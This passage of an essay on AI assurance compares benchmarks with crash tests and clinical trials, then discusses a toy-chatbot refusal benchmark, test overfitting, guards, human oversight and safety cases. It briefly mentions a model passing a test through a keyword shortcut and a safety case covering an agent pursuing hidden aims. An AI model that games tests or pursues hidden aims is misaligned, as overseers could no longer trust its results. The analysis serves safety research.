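Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that deep learning's lack of a causal theory is a more basic problem than an unbounded envelope. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will protect them at any lower speed, they say, because Newton's second law links one speed to another. Clinical trials similarly rely on theories about which patients will respond alike. Without a comparable theory for deep learning, a regulator cannot choose representative tests, and a benchmark of any size gives no assurance about new inputs.

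The crash example is sound, but it requires more than Newton's law. A car's front crumples as it absorbs the energy of the crash, and at half the speed it has a quarter of the energy to absorb. If it crumples the same way at both speeds, the crumpling in the slower crash stops partway along the same path, so the peak force can't be higher than in the faster crash. Like Dijkstra's hammer and nails example, this inference relies on monotonic behaviour, and it requires knowing how the car is built.

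Once carmakers added airbags, the inference from crash tests no longer covered everything that could hurt a passenger. An airbag stays shut below a certain severity of crash and opens violently above it. In the 1990s airbags killed some children and small adults in slow crashes they would probably have survived otherwise, and US regulators added tests with small dummies. Manufacturers can also design a car to do well on a particular test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that rates cars, took seven small SUVs with good ratings for a crash that clips the driver's front corner and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating there.

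Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulation of physical products sometimes fails, but argue that failures help correct the theory. After the airbag deaths, regulators knew to test airbags for small passengers, and after the Air France accident, engineers knew to include hold time. When a network fails, its developers can train it on the failure, but they don't learn a rule for which other inputs are now safe.

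Their example for networks is an invented children's toy, a chatbot that must refuse dangerous requests. The benchmark has three dangerous requests and three safe ones. All the dangerous ones contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do, so a network could pass by refusing any request that contains "help". That network would answer the request "provide instructions for building a bomb", which doesn't contain the word.

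All three dangerous requests in the benchmark also contain "bomb", which is another flaw that they don't mention. A network that looked only for that word would correctly refuse their counterexample, but it would also refuse a child who asked about bath bombs. Six results aren't enough to distinguish these rules from each other or from real understanding. Adding "Can you help me build a tent?" eliminates the rule about "help". Testers can eliminate any shortcut they think of this way, but the network may still use one they haven't thought of.

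A large benchmark can still be informative. If testers draw dangerous requests at random from those that children really make, and the toy refuses all 30,000 of them, it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests. The testers don't need to know what rule the toy uses or have a causal theory of its behavior. Drug trials depend heavily on the same kind of sampling, and doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

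Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a developer tries 100 versions of a model, each of which really fails 0.5% of the time. Each version has a 0.7% chance of a perfect score by luck, so the chance that at least one gets it is about 49% if their failures are independent. For that version, the rule of 3/n gives a limit of 0.3%, below its real failure rate of 0.5%. A fresh test of the chosen version fixes this and is affordable, but the tester must keep the questions secret. It does not help when the model's use changes after the test, as it will with a children's toy.

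They also rule out proof, noting that even showing that a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and solvers settled every ACAS Xu problem in the 2025 competition. Nobody can do this for a large language model at present. The capital-letter property doesn't need a proof, because a few lines of ordinary code can capitalise each sentence after the model has written it. This guard works because someone can write the property down, but no similar code recognises every dangerous request.

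Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators sort uses into two groups. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices or border control, a person must oversee and answer for every decision, however well the model scores. Other products, such as games, would carry warning labels, as cigarettes do. They recognise that an overseer may approve decisions without checking them. EASA likewise says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Some systems have to act too quickly for human oversight. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the example of automated emergency braking, which has to act faster than any driver could. A ban on autonomous AI in dangerous uses would exclude such systems, while EASA's approach could allow one with a narrow envelope and a good guard.

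### Safety cases

When no single kind of evidence is enough, engineers combine several in an assurance case, also called a safety case. This is a structured argument that breaks a claim, such as "the runway camera is safe for approaches in daylight", into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It can combine the envelope, the error counts, the guard and the pilot's role, but it has to explain how they support each other.

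Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be sceptical. In their version, Assurance 2.0, reviewers attach doubts, called defeaters, to any part of it, and the applicant must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the runway camera, one defeater would be that none of the test approaches was on snow. The applicant could answer it by adding winter flights or excluding snow from the envelope.

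The method also separates measurements, such as "the camera made no errors in 30,000 approaches", from conclusions, such as "the camera will be reliable next year". Connecting the two requires a theory. For the tape, the theory is that strength changes gradually below the glass transition. Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation lacks such theories. They say that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence.

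Lee and colleagues explain that safety cases from aviation or nuclear power don't transfer directly to language models because they rely on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, whereas developers often discover what a language model can do after training it. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against, so a safety case may rest instead on the argument, included in their templates, that a model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This argument can be reasonable, but it gives weak support if nobody measured how safe the old arrangement was, and Lee and colleagues note that many such baselines were never formally certified.

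In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warned in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case may no longer show that its writers understand the system, because developers work under time pressure and can have an AI write a coherent document that nobody fully understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should have to show that they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They tried the method on two scenarios, including one about a fictional robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code, but have not yet tested whether the checks measure a decision-maker's understanding.

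An aircraft company that buys TC1225 tape gets published strengths, the conditions behind them, and a procedure for showing that its own material matches. The robot maker would similarly need a safety case for the coding agent, which it could use to build its own. Barrett and colleagues had one from Google DeepMind that covered the risk of an agent pursuing hidden aims, but they report that developers of the most advanced models do not currently make such cases available to customers.
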